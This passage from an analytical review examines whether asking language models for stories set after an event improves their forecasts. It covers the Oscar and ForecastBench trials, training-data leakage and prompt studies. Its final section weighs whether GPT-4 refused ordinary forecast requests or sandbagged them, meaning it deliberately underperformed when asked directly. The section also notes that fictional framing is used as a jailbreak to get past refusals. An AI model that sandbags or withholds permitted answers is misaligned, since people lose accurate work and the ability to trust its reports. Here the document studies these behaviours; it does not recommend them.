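These losses are large for a change of prompt. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), language models improve by about 0.016 Brier points a year on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters. At that rate, the 0.063 that o3 lost on the main set would be about four years of progress, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ.

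Lu concludes that models do worse with a narrative prompt, but the two Qwen models are partial exceptions. Qwen3-235B did slightly better with the narrative prompt on both sets. Qwen3-32B did much better with it on the hold-out set, scoring 0.179 instead of 0.215, but a little worse on the main set.

Chance could explain both exceptions. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary across different samples of questions. For o3 on the main set, the standard errors were 0.0097 with the direct prompt and 0.0196 with the script. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.0097² + 0.0196²), or about 0.022. o3's loss of 0.063 is nearly three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same calculation gives 1.3 standard errors for Qwen3-32B's gain on the hold-out set and about the same for GPT-4.1's loss on the main set, so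 neither result is convincing alone.

The scores aren't independent, because both prompts covered the same questions. Comparing the prompts question by question would have given a more precise answer, but Lu reports only a standard error for each score. The models also shared their questions and news, so 11 losses out of 12 is weaker evidence than 11 losses in 12 separate experiments would be.

### Where the scripts did worst

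Much of the script's harm to accuracy came from questions about economics and finance. On the 82 such questions in the main set, o3 scored 0.135 with the direct prompt and 0.294 with the script, which is worse than answering 50% every time. These questions make up a quarter of the set but about 60% of o3's total loss. All 12 models did worse on them with the script.

Lu notes that many economics questions split one figure into ranges, asking separately, for example, whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. A model writing a script has to choose an ending, and could easily choose the wrong range with confidence. But o3's score on the 34 economics questions in the hold-out set was almost the same with either prompt, so the main set may just have contained some questions on which the scripts produced poor forecasts.

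The questions most like the Oscar trials gave mixed results. On the 16 arts and recreation questions in the main set, seven of the 12 models did better with the script. On the six in the hold-out set, only four did. (The paper's tables of scores by subject appear to swap o3-pro's two rows for the main set. Its "narrative" scores, weighted by the number of questions, average exactly its overall direct score, and its "direct" scores average its overall narrative score. The count of seven corrects for this.)

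The scripts also affected calibration. With the direct prompt, models were typically overconfident, especially about events they thought likely. With the script, both Claude Sonnet models became strongly underconfident and gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Forecasting 50% for such events gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for forecasting 80%. Both o3 and o3-pro were better calibrated with the direct prompt.

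### What else differed between the prompts

The rule that the experts are never wrong makes the result hard to interpret. Lu added it because the models sometimes wrote scripts in which the two men admitted their forecast had been wrong. But such a script can contain a good forecast. If a model assigns an event a 30% chance, some of its scripts should say that the event happened after the experts had put it at 30%. Lu's rules forbid this, so the model has to raise the number above 50% or change the ending.

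The rule could also push probabilities towards 0% or 100%, the only forecasts that an infallible expert who knows the outcome would give. This may have happened with o3, whose standard error on the main set doubled with the script. Its errors therefore varied more between questions, as they would if more of its forecasts were extreme. On the hold-out set, its standard error barely changed and its loss was much smaller. But the Claude models moved towards 50%, so extreme forecasts can't explain every loss.

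The narrative prompt also left less room for reasoning. It limits the answer to 150 words and, unlike the direct prompt, doesn't ask for base rates (how often similar events happen) or arguments on both sides. This may have hurt models that reason only in their visible answers. It explains less about o3, which can reason at length before it answers and still had one of the larger losses on the main set.

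The two prompts may also have led the models to use the news differently. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), which tested direct prompts with and without recent news, reports that news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models fixed on rumours or gave too much weight to the latest events. A model looking for material for a script might rely more on a dramatic headline than a model asked directly for a forecast, but Lu didn't test this.

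A second script with the same two men, word limit and news, but set on the day the question opened, with the outcome still unknown, would have separated some of these explanations. If it had scored as badly as the script set afterwards, the script form would explain the poor score. If it had matched the direct prompt, the explanation would be the later date or the rules about being right.

In the Oscar trials, part of the stories' advantage came from avoiding refusals. Lu's test also gave the script little chance to help in this way, because the models generally answered the direct prompt, apart from nine questions about China and Taiwan that DeepSeek's service blocked. Lu concludes that answers obtained through "jailbreaks", prompts that use a fictional setting to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse, may be less accurate than the model's ordinary answers.

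### A premortem among 38 prompts

Researchers can also prompt a model to imagine the future without having it write a script. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 prompts with a control prompt that asked only for a percentage. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 ForecastBench questions that came due in December 2024, and gave the models no news.

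One of the 37 prompts is a premortem. The model has to imagine that it is "one year from now and the outcome has definitely occurred" and explain the chain of events, then do the same assuming the outcome has definitely not occurred, and finally give a forecast. Klein's premortem covers only failure, so this version is closer to the task of the baseball fans who explained wins by two different teams. It also presents both outcomes as certain, which was the condition that mattered in the 1989 experiments.

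The table shows how the premortem and some related prompts changed the Brier score. A minus sign means that the forecasts improved.

| Prompt | What it asks the model to do | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Pros and cons | List reasons for and against | −0.009 |
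| Premortem | Explain both outcomes from a year ahead | −0.008 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | Imagine the event happening and not happening | −0.007 |
| Simulated dialogue | Write a discussion between two people who disagree | +0.009 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior and update it step by step | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five answers and choose the best | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse. The premortem's standard error was about 0.005, so its true effect could plausibly range from an improvement of 0.019 to a loss of 0.003. A simpler analysis, which ignored differences between questions and models, estimated an improvement of 0.013. This was significant only before the researchers corrected for the number of prompts. Among 37 prompts with no effect, about two would appear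 significant by chance at the usual threshold.

Asking for pros and cons, without imagining a future, worked about as well as the premortem. Presenting imagined outcomes as certain therefore produced no detectable gain in accuracy over listing pros and cons.

The premortem's wording didn't suit many of the questions. One was whether the average temperature at an airport in Clermont-Ferrand would be higher on December 15 than on December 8. It is odd to explain that result from "one year from now", and there is little to say about the events leading up to it. A premortem might have done better if it had been dated just after each question's deadline and used on longer-range questions about politics or technology.

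Schoenegger and colleagues then tried combinations of prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining the premortem with the hypothetical scenarios worsened the Brier score by 0.004. A long prompt that combined the premortem with base rates, pros and cons, and other ideas from research on people improved the score by 0.009. Neither change was significant.

Only one prompt in this second study made a significant difference, a loss of 0.023. Superforecasters wrote it for ForecastBench. The model has to give the odds that a statement would turn out to be true "if you could fast-forward and find out", which slightly resembles forecasting from a future standpoint. But the model also has to work with odds and revise them under several conditions, and any of these steps could have caused the loss.

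Asking for base rates improved forecasts by only about 0.01, so leaving that request out of Lu's script probably explains only a small part of the script's average loss of 0.04. But asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened forecasts by 0.03 even without a story, so awkward instructions can evidently do nearly as much harm as Lu's script did.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test, and it concerns the quality of reasons. It studied whether a model can name in advance the questions on which its forecasts will depend. The paper defines a crux as a smaller question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion.

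The researchers used 11 different prompts to ask GPT-5.4 for the likely cruxes of 15 Metaculus events. One prompt was a premortem set after the question's resolution date. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, had forecast each event about 30 times, running its own web searches each time. Another model then compared these forecasts in pairs and picked out the factual questions on which they disagreed.

The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than if the researchers had shuffled the two lists at random. For a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, one predicted crux was whether the company would keep enough cash and borrowing capacity. That was sensible, but the forecasts depended instead on factors such as the company's score on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk.

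This result gives some reason to doubt that a premortem finds the reasons that matter most to a model's forecast. But Reber and colleagues analyzed the 11 prompts together, so the premortem may have done better or worse than the others. GPT-5.4 also saw only the question, while the forecasting model had search results. That difference can't fully explain the poor predictions, because they were also poor for 59 basketball games in which one model made both the predictions and the forecasts from the same scouting reports. These results don't show whether the reasons were correct or the probabilities accurate.

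Metaculus also runs tournaments for forecasting programs, or bots, and asks the makers how their bots work. In Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?*, from spring 2026, bots that considered future scenarios scored slightly worse than the others (a correlation of −0.10 across 41 bots), as did bots that had a model criticise its own forecasts (−0.07). Both correlations could easily be due to chance, and considering scenarios isn't the same as narrating from a later date. Makers who used scenarios may also have used weak models, so the survey can't separate the two effects.

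Other work on prompts shows that an apparent improvement can disappear in live forecasting. In June 2025 Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, used a program to search automatically for better prompts, judging them by how closely their forecasts matched those of Metaculus users. By that measure, the new prompts produced a significant gain for GPT-4.1-nano, a moderate one for GPT-4.1 and none for DeepSeek-R1. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, the new GPT-4.1 prompt then did worse than the original in a live tournament, averaging 2.76 points per question against 4.71. The synthesis also reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did badly in two rounds of these experiments, which is consistent with the result from Schoenegger and colleagues.

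Platt scaling, which adjusts a forecaster's probabilities using a formula fitted to the outcomes of earlier forecasts, can improve forecasts more than most changes to a prompt's wording. Metaculus found that it improved its bots' Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, slightly more than the best of the 37 prompts gained over the control. A narrative prompt meant to reduce a model's overconfidence should be compared with this kind of correction.

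### How well models forecast when asked directly

Newer models have replaced all those tested by Lu and by Schoenegger and colleagues. In the spring 2026 survey, bot makers were using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The older results are evidence about how prompts affected the models tested, but not about how accurate current models are.

Lu's comparison of o3 with expert forecasters is misleading because it sets a median against an average. Lu reports a median score of 0.0225 for the experts, far better than o3's average of 0.135 over questions, but a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst misses were. The experts' average was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered. Those were only part of the main set, so the averages don't show that o3 was better either.

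Metaculus has compared humans and bots more directly by giving the same questions to a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of leading bots before anyone knew the answers. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
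|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Their lead in the spring was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. However, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer tournament. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots nearly tied with the Pros.

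Results on ForecastBench are similar. In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI.

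The superforecasters in that comparison last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical model to extend their results to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people's past performance. Good Judgment owns the Superforecaster trademark, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the method becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus result doesn't have this weakness, because the Pros and the bots forecast in the same season.

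Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters see the current market price. A system could therefore do well by copying it. After correcting for the testing of 527 forecasters, Dominus found that none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the price by August 2026.

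De Neufville wrote that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were close. Bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems.

Cassi's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. The steps the Forecasting Research Institute describes don't include writing a story set after the event, and nobody appears to have published a test of adding that step to a system this accurate.

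## Whether the models already knew the outcomes

A language model that names the right winner of a past event may have read the result during training. This is a particular concern for the Oscar trials, because Pham and Cunningham ran them a year after the ceremony and OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret. It is less of a concern for Lu's test, because the questions opened after the models' published training cutoffs. Having seen the results could also improve accuracy more for stories than for direct questions, because a scene set at the ceremony would normally include a result.

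### Training data from after the cutoff

GPT-4's training data includes some text from after September 2021. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the "vast majority" of the data from the first stage of training ends in that month. A footnote adds that both this stage and later ones included "a small amount of more recent data". OpenAI doesn't say how much, how recent or on what subjects.

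If only 0.01% of a trillion-word training set came from after the cutoff, that would still be 100 million words, or about a thousand novels. The Oscars took place on March 27, 2022, almost a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the recent data could have included reports of the winners.

Paleka and colleagues point out that only a model's release date sets a firm limit on what it can have read. They suggest that researchers who can't wait for events after the release leave a gap of a few months after the published cutoff. The Oscar trials, with a gap of six months, meet this looser standard but not the stricter one.

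Published cutoffs can also be too late. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on dated facts and found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, although OpenAI's published cutoff was in mid-2024. When prompted for its cutoff, the model output September 2021.

A model's knowledge tends to decline gradually as events get closer to its cutoff. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff*, Mazur (2023) asked GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, when each of 168 celebrities had died, repeating each question 50 times. The model was right 92% of the time for deaths in January 2022, 77% for January 2023, and less than half the time for March 2023. For Bud Grant, a former football coach who died that month, it sometimes gave the right date and sometimes answered that he was still alive. Its answers showed no knowledge of deaths from April 2023, its official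 cutoff, onward.

Mazur's results make the Oscar percentages harder to interpret. Jessica Chastain won Best Actress in 42% of GPT-4's stories, which could reflect a close race between the nominees or a fact that the model recalled only sometimes.

### Facts in prompts and search results

The Oscar prompts listed the nominees, who were announced in February 2022. The lists ruled out many people who had looked like contenders in September 2021, such as Bradley Cooper, whom several awards forecasters then expected to win Best Supporting Actor. This made both the story prompts and the direct questions easier than a true forecast from September 2021. The lists can't explain why the stories did better, because both kinds of prompt contained the same names.

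Troy Kotsur was listed first among the supporting actors, out of alphabetical order. This may have been a subtler clue to the result, if someone moved him there because he had won.

A question's presence in a test can even reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher uses the question in 2025 as one with a known answer, the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had this kind of flaw. The Oscar questions don't have it, because the ceremony would have produced a winner in any case.

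Models that search the web can find the answer there. Researchers usually try to prevent this by restricting the search to pages from before the event, but the dates are unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo in pages dated January to September 2024, they found one that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize it won that October. A search for "wuhan" in pages dated before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Even if every page in such a search were old, the ranking would still reflect later events.

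FutureSearch considers leakage in retrospective forecasting "extremely hard to stamp out". One way to detect it is to have a language model score how much each search result gives away about the outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, the model is told to look for obvious later news, but also for organisations that didn't exist at the forecast date and old secrets that came out after it.

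Lu's main set carries some of this risk because Lu collected its news after the events. The Oscar trials probably don't, because according to Pham and Cunningham, OpenAI first offered optional web search to paying users about May 12, 2023, after the research assistants had finished collecting the Oscar answers. The assistants were still collecting the economic answers at that point, but neither of them turned web search on.

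### The basketball and lottery tests

Pham and Cunningham looked for leakage by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about facts that nobody could have worked out in September 2021. They asked which teams reached the Final Four of the 2022 college basketball championship, which team won it, what the winning lottery numbers were on several dates, and which films earned the most from January to April 2022. Neither model got any of these right, with either kind of prompt.

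The basketball result is the most useful evidence on whether GPT-4 already had the outcomes in its training data. The championship ended about a week after the Oscars, and American newspapers covered it heavily. If the training data had covered the spring of 2022 widely, it would probably have included the winner, and asking GPT-4 for a story would have had a good chance of producing the winner's name.

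The lottery numbers are much weaker evidence because few people write about them, so a model could easily fail to recall numbers drawn well before its cutoff. Pham and Cunningham didn't check this by asking about earlier draws or championships. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran such a check on a later version of GPT-4 in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. The model knew none of 20 major events from after its cutoff but correctly answered all 20 questions about earlier events, so poor recall alone doesn't explain its failures on the later ones.

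Even a well-designed recall test can miss facts that a model has stored. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that a correct answer proves a model has stored a fact, but that after a wrong answer, another prompt might still retrieve it. The small amount of recent text in GPT-4's training data could also have covered the Oscars but not basketball.

Other tests suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had little information about 2022. *Global-Liar* (2024) found that both were less accurate at judging statements from after September 2021, with the odds of a correct answer falling by half. For example, a model with a 75% chance of judging an older statement correctly (odds of 3 to 1) would have a 60% chance with a newer one (1.5 to 1).

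At the Oscars ceremony, Will Smith slapped the comedian Chris Rock on stage. In the autumn of 2023, The Decoder's *ChatGPT might have been updated with more recent information* reported that GPT-4 had begun to mention the slap to some users but not to others. It didn't mention the slap in the reporter's own test. At least some versions of GPT-4 still seemed to lack information about the most famous event of the evening several months after the Oscar trials.

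Pham and Cunningham could have used Will Smith's slap to test their results. They had hundreds of scenes in which a family watches the 2022 Oscars, and if Smith had hit someone in even a few of them, leakage would have been the obvious explanation. They report who won in the scenes, but not whether the scenes contained details that no one could have predicted.

### The May 2024 repeat

Pham and Cunningham repeated their experiment in May 2024, when OpenAI had updated both models. GPT-4's cutoff was now December 2023, well after the Oscars. They give January 2022 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5, two months before the ceremony. These are the shares of answers that named the winner in the three awards for which they report new results:

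| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor: Will Smith | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Actress: Jessica Chastain | 52% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Picture: *CODA* | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

GPT-4's training data now covered *CODA*'s victory, yet the model named the film in only 2% of its direct answers. When asked for a scene, it named the film every time. Narration helped GPT-4 recall a fact that direct questions usually missed, so the increase doesn't show that narration improved its forecasting.

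The direct prompt's wording may have caused the difference. It asks which nominee is "most likely to win", which implies that the ceremony hasn't happened yet, and GPT-4 may have answered accordingly. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, told users that GPT-4 Turbo had training data up to April 2023 but would generally give September 2021 as its cutoff when asked. It advised them to state the later cutoff in their instructions to get answers about recent events. A scene set on the night of the Oscars could have a similar effect. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the same direct wording produced Smith's name every time.

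Paleka and colleagues give a similar example involving GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, and it answered that it knew of no meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that this may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

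If a little text about the results had slipped into GPT-4's training data by 2023, asking for stories might therefore have revealed it when direct questions did not. Pham and Cunningham conclude that GPT-4 was relying only on text from before the cutoff, because it was much less accurate in 2023 than in 2024. Its stories named *CODA* 18% of the time in 2023 and every time in 2024. The lower accuracy shows that GPT-4 had much less information about the results in 2023. But a model trained on a few mentions of an event will also be less accurate than one trained on thousands, so the comparison can't rule out a small leak.

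By May 2024 OpenAI had built web search into GPT-4 for all paying users, and Pham and Cunningham don't say whether they switched it off for the repeat. If they didn't, some of the correct answers may have come from the web instead of the training data. They also don't report repeating the basketball and lottery tests. If GPT-4 had still failed those tests with the results in its training data, its failures in 2023 would have been little evidence that the results were missing from its training data then.

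GPT-3.5's results are harder to explain. It named Smith every time, although the ceremony took place two months after its cutoff. This could be a forecast, since Smith was the favourite by then. Its choice of Chastain is more surprising, because GPT-3.5 had never named her in 2023, and awards forecasters had considered Kristen Stewart the favourite in late 2021. Either a few more months of news changed the model's choice, or its training data included some information about the results despite the cutoff. It still never named *CODA*, so it evidently didn't have a full list of winners.

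In 2024, GPT-3.5 did almost equally well on all three awards with stories and with direct questions. This contradicts Pham and Cunningham's claim that stories "consistently outperformed" direct questions in both years.

The economic results from 2024 also show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the outcome was missing from a model's training data. GPT-4's training data now included the inflation figures for 2022, but the fictional Jerome Powell still got them wrong. Pham and Cunningham suggest that GPT-4 mixed up several measures of inflation because the prompt didn't specify one. For unemployment, which has one standard measure, the fictional Powell gave the published figures in every trial. In 2023 GPT-4's unemployment figures had been close to the truth but had varied from one answer to the next, so they look more like estimates than remembered figures.

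### What observers expected in September 2021

GPT-4 could have picked Will Smith without any leakage, because people who followed the awards in September 2021 already expected him to win. His film *King Richard* premiered at the Telluride festival that month, and The Week's *Will Smith may be headed toward his 1st Oscar win* reported that *Variety* ranked him first. A *Vanity Fair* critic wrote that Smith "is gonna win that Oscar". AARP's *oscars 2022 predictions* instead predicted a win for Denzel Washington, but AwardsWatch's *2022 Oscar Predictions* (2022) said the following February that Smith had been the clear favourite since Telluride.

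For Best Actress, by contrast, Thatcher's *2021 Oscar Shortlists* still had Stewart as the favourite in late 2021, with Chastain as a likely nominee. GPT-4 also named Stewart most often when asked directly, but its stories favoured Chastain, who won.

Ariana DeBose was a contender for Best Supporting Actress but not the favourite. In September, AwardsWatch put Kirsten Dunst first in *2022 Oscar Predictions* (2021), and The Awards Connection ranked DeBose fifth. The Playlist's *Best Supporting Actress Oscars 2022 Predictions & Contenders* (2021) named her in October as one of four likely nominees, with "no clear winner". DeBose won the award in 99% of GPT-4's stories.

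Kotsur is the hardest to explain. Music City Drive-In's *Supporting Actor* (2021) made the most favorable early forecast, listing him among the five nominees on September 3, but it predicted that Cooper would win. Other forecasters thought Kotsur would not be nominated. The table shows how three forecasts ranked four of the eventual nominees: Thatcher's *2021 Oscar Predictions* (2021) on September 19, The Awards Connection on September 23, and AwardsWatch (2021) in October. J. K. Simmons, the fifth nominee, wasn't in any of the three top tens.

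| Date of ranking | Kodi Smit-McPhee | Ciarán Hinds | Jesse Plemons | Troy Kotsur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 19 | 6th | 8th | 10th | 13th |
| September 23 | 9th | 7th | 8th | 10th |
| October | 2nd | 3rd | 9th | 8th |

Someone who had these rankings and then learned who the nominees were would probably have picked Smit-McPhee or Hinds. In October, after GPT-4's main training data had ended, Filmotomy's *Best Supporting Actor Oscars Predictions (October)* called Kotsur one to watch because he had been nominated for a Gotham Award. AwardsWatch still ranked him second to Smit-McPhee in February 2022, when the nominees were known. Yet GPT-4 gave Kotsur the award in all 100 scenes.

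GPT-4's preference for Kotsur is surprising, even if it was slight. It could have come from his place at the top of the list, or from the demands of the story, since an Oscar for a deaf actor in a film about a deaf family makes a moving end to a scene.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether simulated ignorance works by telling nine models to use only what was known before January 1, 2023. They used 477 resolved questions from Metaculus (470 elsewhere in the paper). The answers to 201 of the questions came before every model's cutoff. The answers to the other 276 came after every model's cutoff, so the models really didn't know them.

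If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have scored about the same on both sets. It closed only 48% of the gap, which suggests that the models were still using what they knew. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If they are right, knowledge of the Oscars would be hard to suppress too.

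The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring about 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions therefore probably came from having the outcomes in its training data.

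Human forecasts point the same way. Metaculus users' early forecasts scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for people. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (The paper presents these as scores with the instruction, but the gap of 0.13 is about twice the gaps it reports elsewhere for that condition, so 0.11 is probably the score without it.)

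Reading a model's reasoning didn't reveal the problem, because a model can argue from base rates and sensible general principles and still give a memorised answer. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the explanations they gave for their forecasts didn't mention later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067).

Sometimes the leak is obvious. In an example from *ExAnte* (2025), a model had to write about Facebook as if it were the end of 2011, but it mentioned that the company had gone public in May 2012. When told to check for later information and revise its answer, the model wrote that the "2012 IPO raised $16 billion".

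A future narrative prompt is the opposite of simulated ignorance, because the model writes characters who already know what happened. A model that can't suppress an outcome when told to is even less likely to suppress it when writing such a story. For events before the training cutoff, comparing stories with direct questions could therefore measure only how well each prompt brings out stored facts.

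### Memorised economic data

Economic figures carry the same risk. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for past US unemployment rates, and its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its cutoff and 0.26 points for later months. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and judge whether economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was correct for 98.0% of the quarters after 2010, compared with 97.6% of the earlier quarters, which the instruction allowed it to use.

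GPT-4o was right 40% of the time for quarters after its real cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had data up to February 2025, which covers five complete quarters after the cutoff, so this probably means two right answers out of five. Five quarters are far too few to measure its skill as a forecaster, but the fall from 98% is hard to explain unless the model had memorized the earlier outcomes.

They argue that no instruction can solve the problem. When a model is told to ignore later data, it may get an answer right by forecasting well or by remembering, and wrong by forecasting badly or by imitating the mistakes people made at the time. Hiding the details doesn't reliably work either. They gave GPT-4o a company's earnings announcement with the names, numbers, places and dates removed, and it still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

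Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend testing models on events after their cutoffs, and they cite Pham and Cunningham's study as an example. Researchers have largely adopted this approach. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle biomedical research, uses only papers that came out after June 2026, the latest cutoff of any model in the test. Its designers also excluded 95 papers because earlier versions had appeared online. But the closer a model's cutoff is to the present, the fewer events have happened since then to test it on.

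### Models trained only on older text

The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before a set date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite three projects that did this, by Sarkar, Rahimikia and Drinkall, and He and colleagues. These researchers trained models on text in date order and saved versions along the way, so that no version was trained on text later than its own date.

Such models would allow a direct test of the Oscar result. A researcher could give the story prompt and the direct prompt to one version trained on text up to September 2021 and another trained on text up to April 2022. Any advantage for stories in the earlier version could not come from stored results. The advantage in the later version would show how much more stories can gain when the training data includes the results. The examples used to train each version to follow instructions would also have to come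 from before its cutoff date. No one appears to have tried narrative prompts on a model of this kind.

### How much of the 2023 gain leakage could explain

In 2023, GPT-4 named the winner 52 percentage points more often in stories than in direct answers, averaged over the five awards. Smith's award accounted for about 16 of those points, Kotsur's for 15, DeBose's for 13, Chastain's for 6 and *CODA*'s for 3.

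Leakage isn't needed to explain Smith's share, because informed observers already expected him to win. It probably isn't needed to explain DeBose's either. GPT-3.5 apparently didn't know the results, since its stories hardly ever named Kotsur and never named Chastain or *CODA*, yet DeBose won in most of its stories too.

The result for Kotsur is the best evidence of a leak, and the result for *CODA* is the best evidence against one. Suppose GPT-4 had a 90% chance of favouring Kotsur if its training data included the winners, and a 20% chance if it didn't. His victory in the stories then multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. Suppose also that GPT-4 had an 80% chance of naming *CODA* most often if its training data included the winners, and a 5% chance if it didn't. Its failure to do so multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Together the two results multiply the odds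 of a leak by about 0.95, which barely changes them.

These probabilities are only guesses. If a leak were so slight that GPT-4 would recall *CODA* only half the time, the two results together would multiply the odds of a leak by about 2.4. That would not be enough to show that a leak had happened, especially as the order of the names could also explain the result for Kotsur.

Leakage could therefore plausibly explain 15 of the 52 points gained, those for Kotsur. If it also explained all the gains on DeBose, Chastain and *CODA*, it would account for 37 points, or about 70% of the total. But the failed basketball questions and the low figure for *CODA* make so large a leak unlikely. Leakage is even less likely to explain the gains for GPT-3.5, which were largest on Smith and DeBose, because its answers gave little evidence of leakage about the other winners.

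## Whether the story lifts a refusal or reveals sandbagging

Leakage probably explains only part of GPT-4's gain on the 2022 Oscars. The stories may have scored better mainly because GPT-4 had to name a winner in a scene that ended with an announcement, but named nobody or several people in many of the direct answers that Pham and Cunningham collected. Another possibility is that GPT-4 could forecast well but held back when asked directly.

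### Four reasons for a poor direct forecast

Suppose a manager asks an engineer whether a software project will be late and learns nothing useful. The engineer may have no idea. The engineer may decline to answer because the company's lawyers have told staff not to predict delivery dates. The engineer may think a delay is likely but say it could go either way. Or the engineer may be sure of a delay but say "on time" to protect the team's budget.

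A language model's direct forecast can be poor for similar reasons, and each predicts a different result when researchers ask for a story instead.

| Reason | Typical direct answer | Expected result in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | A definite answer that is often wrong | A definite ending that is wrong about as often |
| Refusal | No forecast | A definite ending, right about as often as the direct answers that do name a winner |
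| Cautious wording | Several names, or a probability too close to 50% | The model's favourite wins, which helps if the caution was excessive |
| Sandbagging | A definite answer, worse than the model could give | Better picks, but only if the model doesn't also hold back in fiction |

A model that refuses or sandbags may have a better forecast than it gives, so the two are easy to confuse. Readers can recognize a refusal from the answer, but a sandbagged forecast looks like an honest mistake.

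### Refusals in the Oscar trials

The effect of refusals can be separated from the effect of better picks with a simple formula:

share of answers that are right = share that name one winner × share of those that are right

For Best Actor, GPT-4's 100 direct answers were 48 refusals, 26 lists of several names, 19 picks of Will Smith and 7 of Denzel Washington. Only 26 answers named a single winner, and the 19 for Smith (73%) were right. The formula gives 0.26 × 0.73, or 19%.

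If all 100 answers had named one person and been as accurate as those 26, 73 would have named Smith, compared with 97 of the stories. Refusals and lists therefore account for about 54 of the 78 points between the direct answers and the stories. They can't account for the whole gap, because if the stories had only made GPT-4 name one person, Washington should have won in roughly a quarter of them, and he won in none.

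The Best Actress results are different. When asked directly, GPT-4 named Jessica Chastain, who won, 13 times, Kristen Stewart 26 times and Olivia Colman 20 times, so about 22% of its 59 single picks were right. If it had named one actress every time in the same proportions, Chastain's total would have risen only to about 22, and Stewart would still have led her by two to one. In the stories, Chastain led Stewart by 42 to 24.

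Something besides refusals must have changed GPT-4's choice. When writing the stories, GPT-4 may have tended to pick the first name listed, since Chastain came first in the alphabetical list of nominees and Troy Kotsur came first in his list, which was out of order. Leakage or the demands of the plot could also explain the change.

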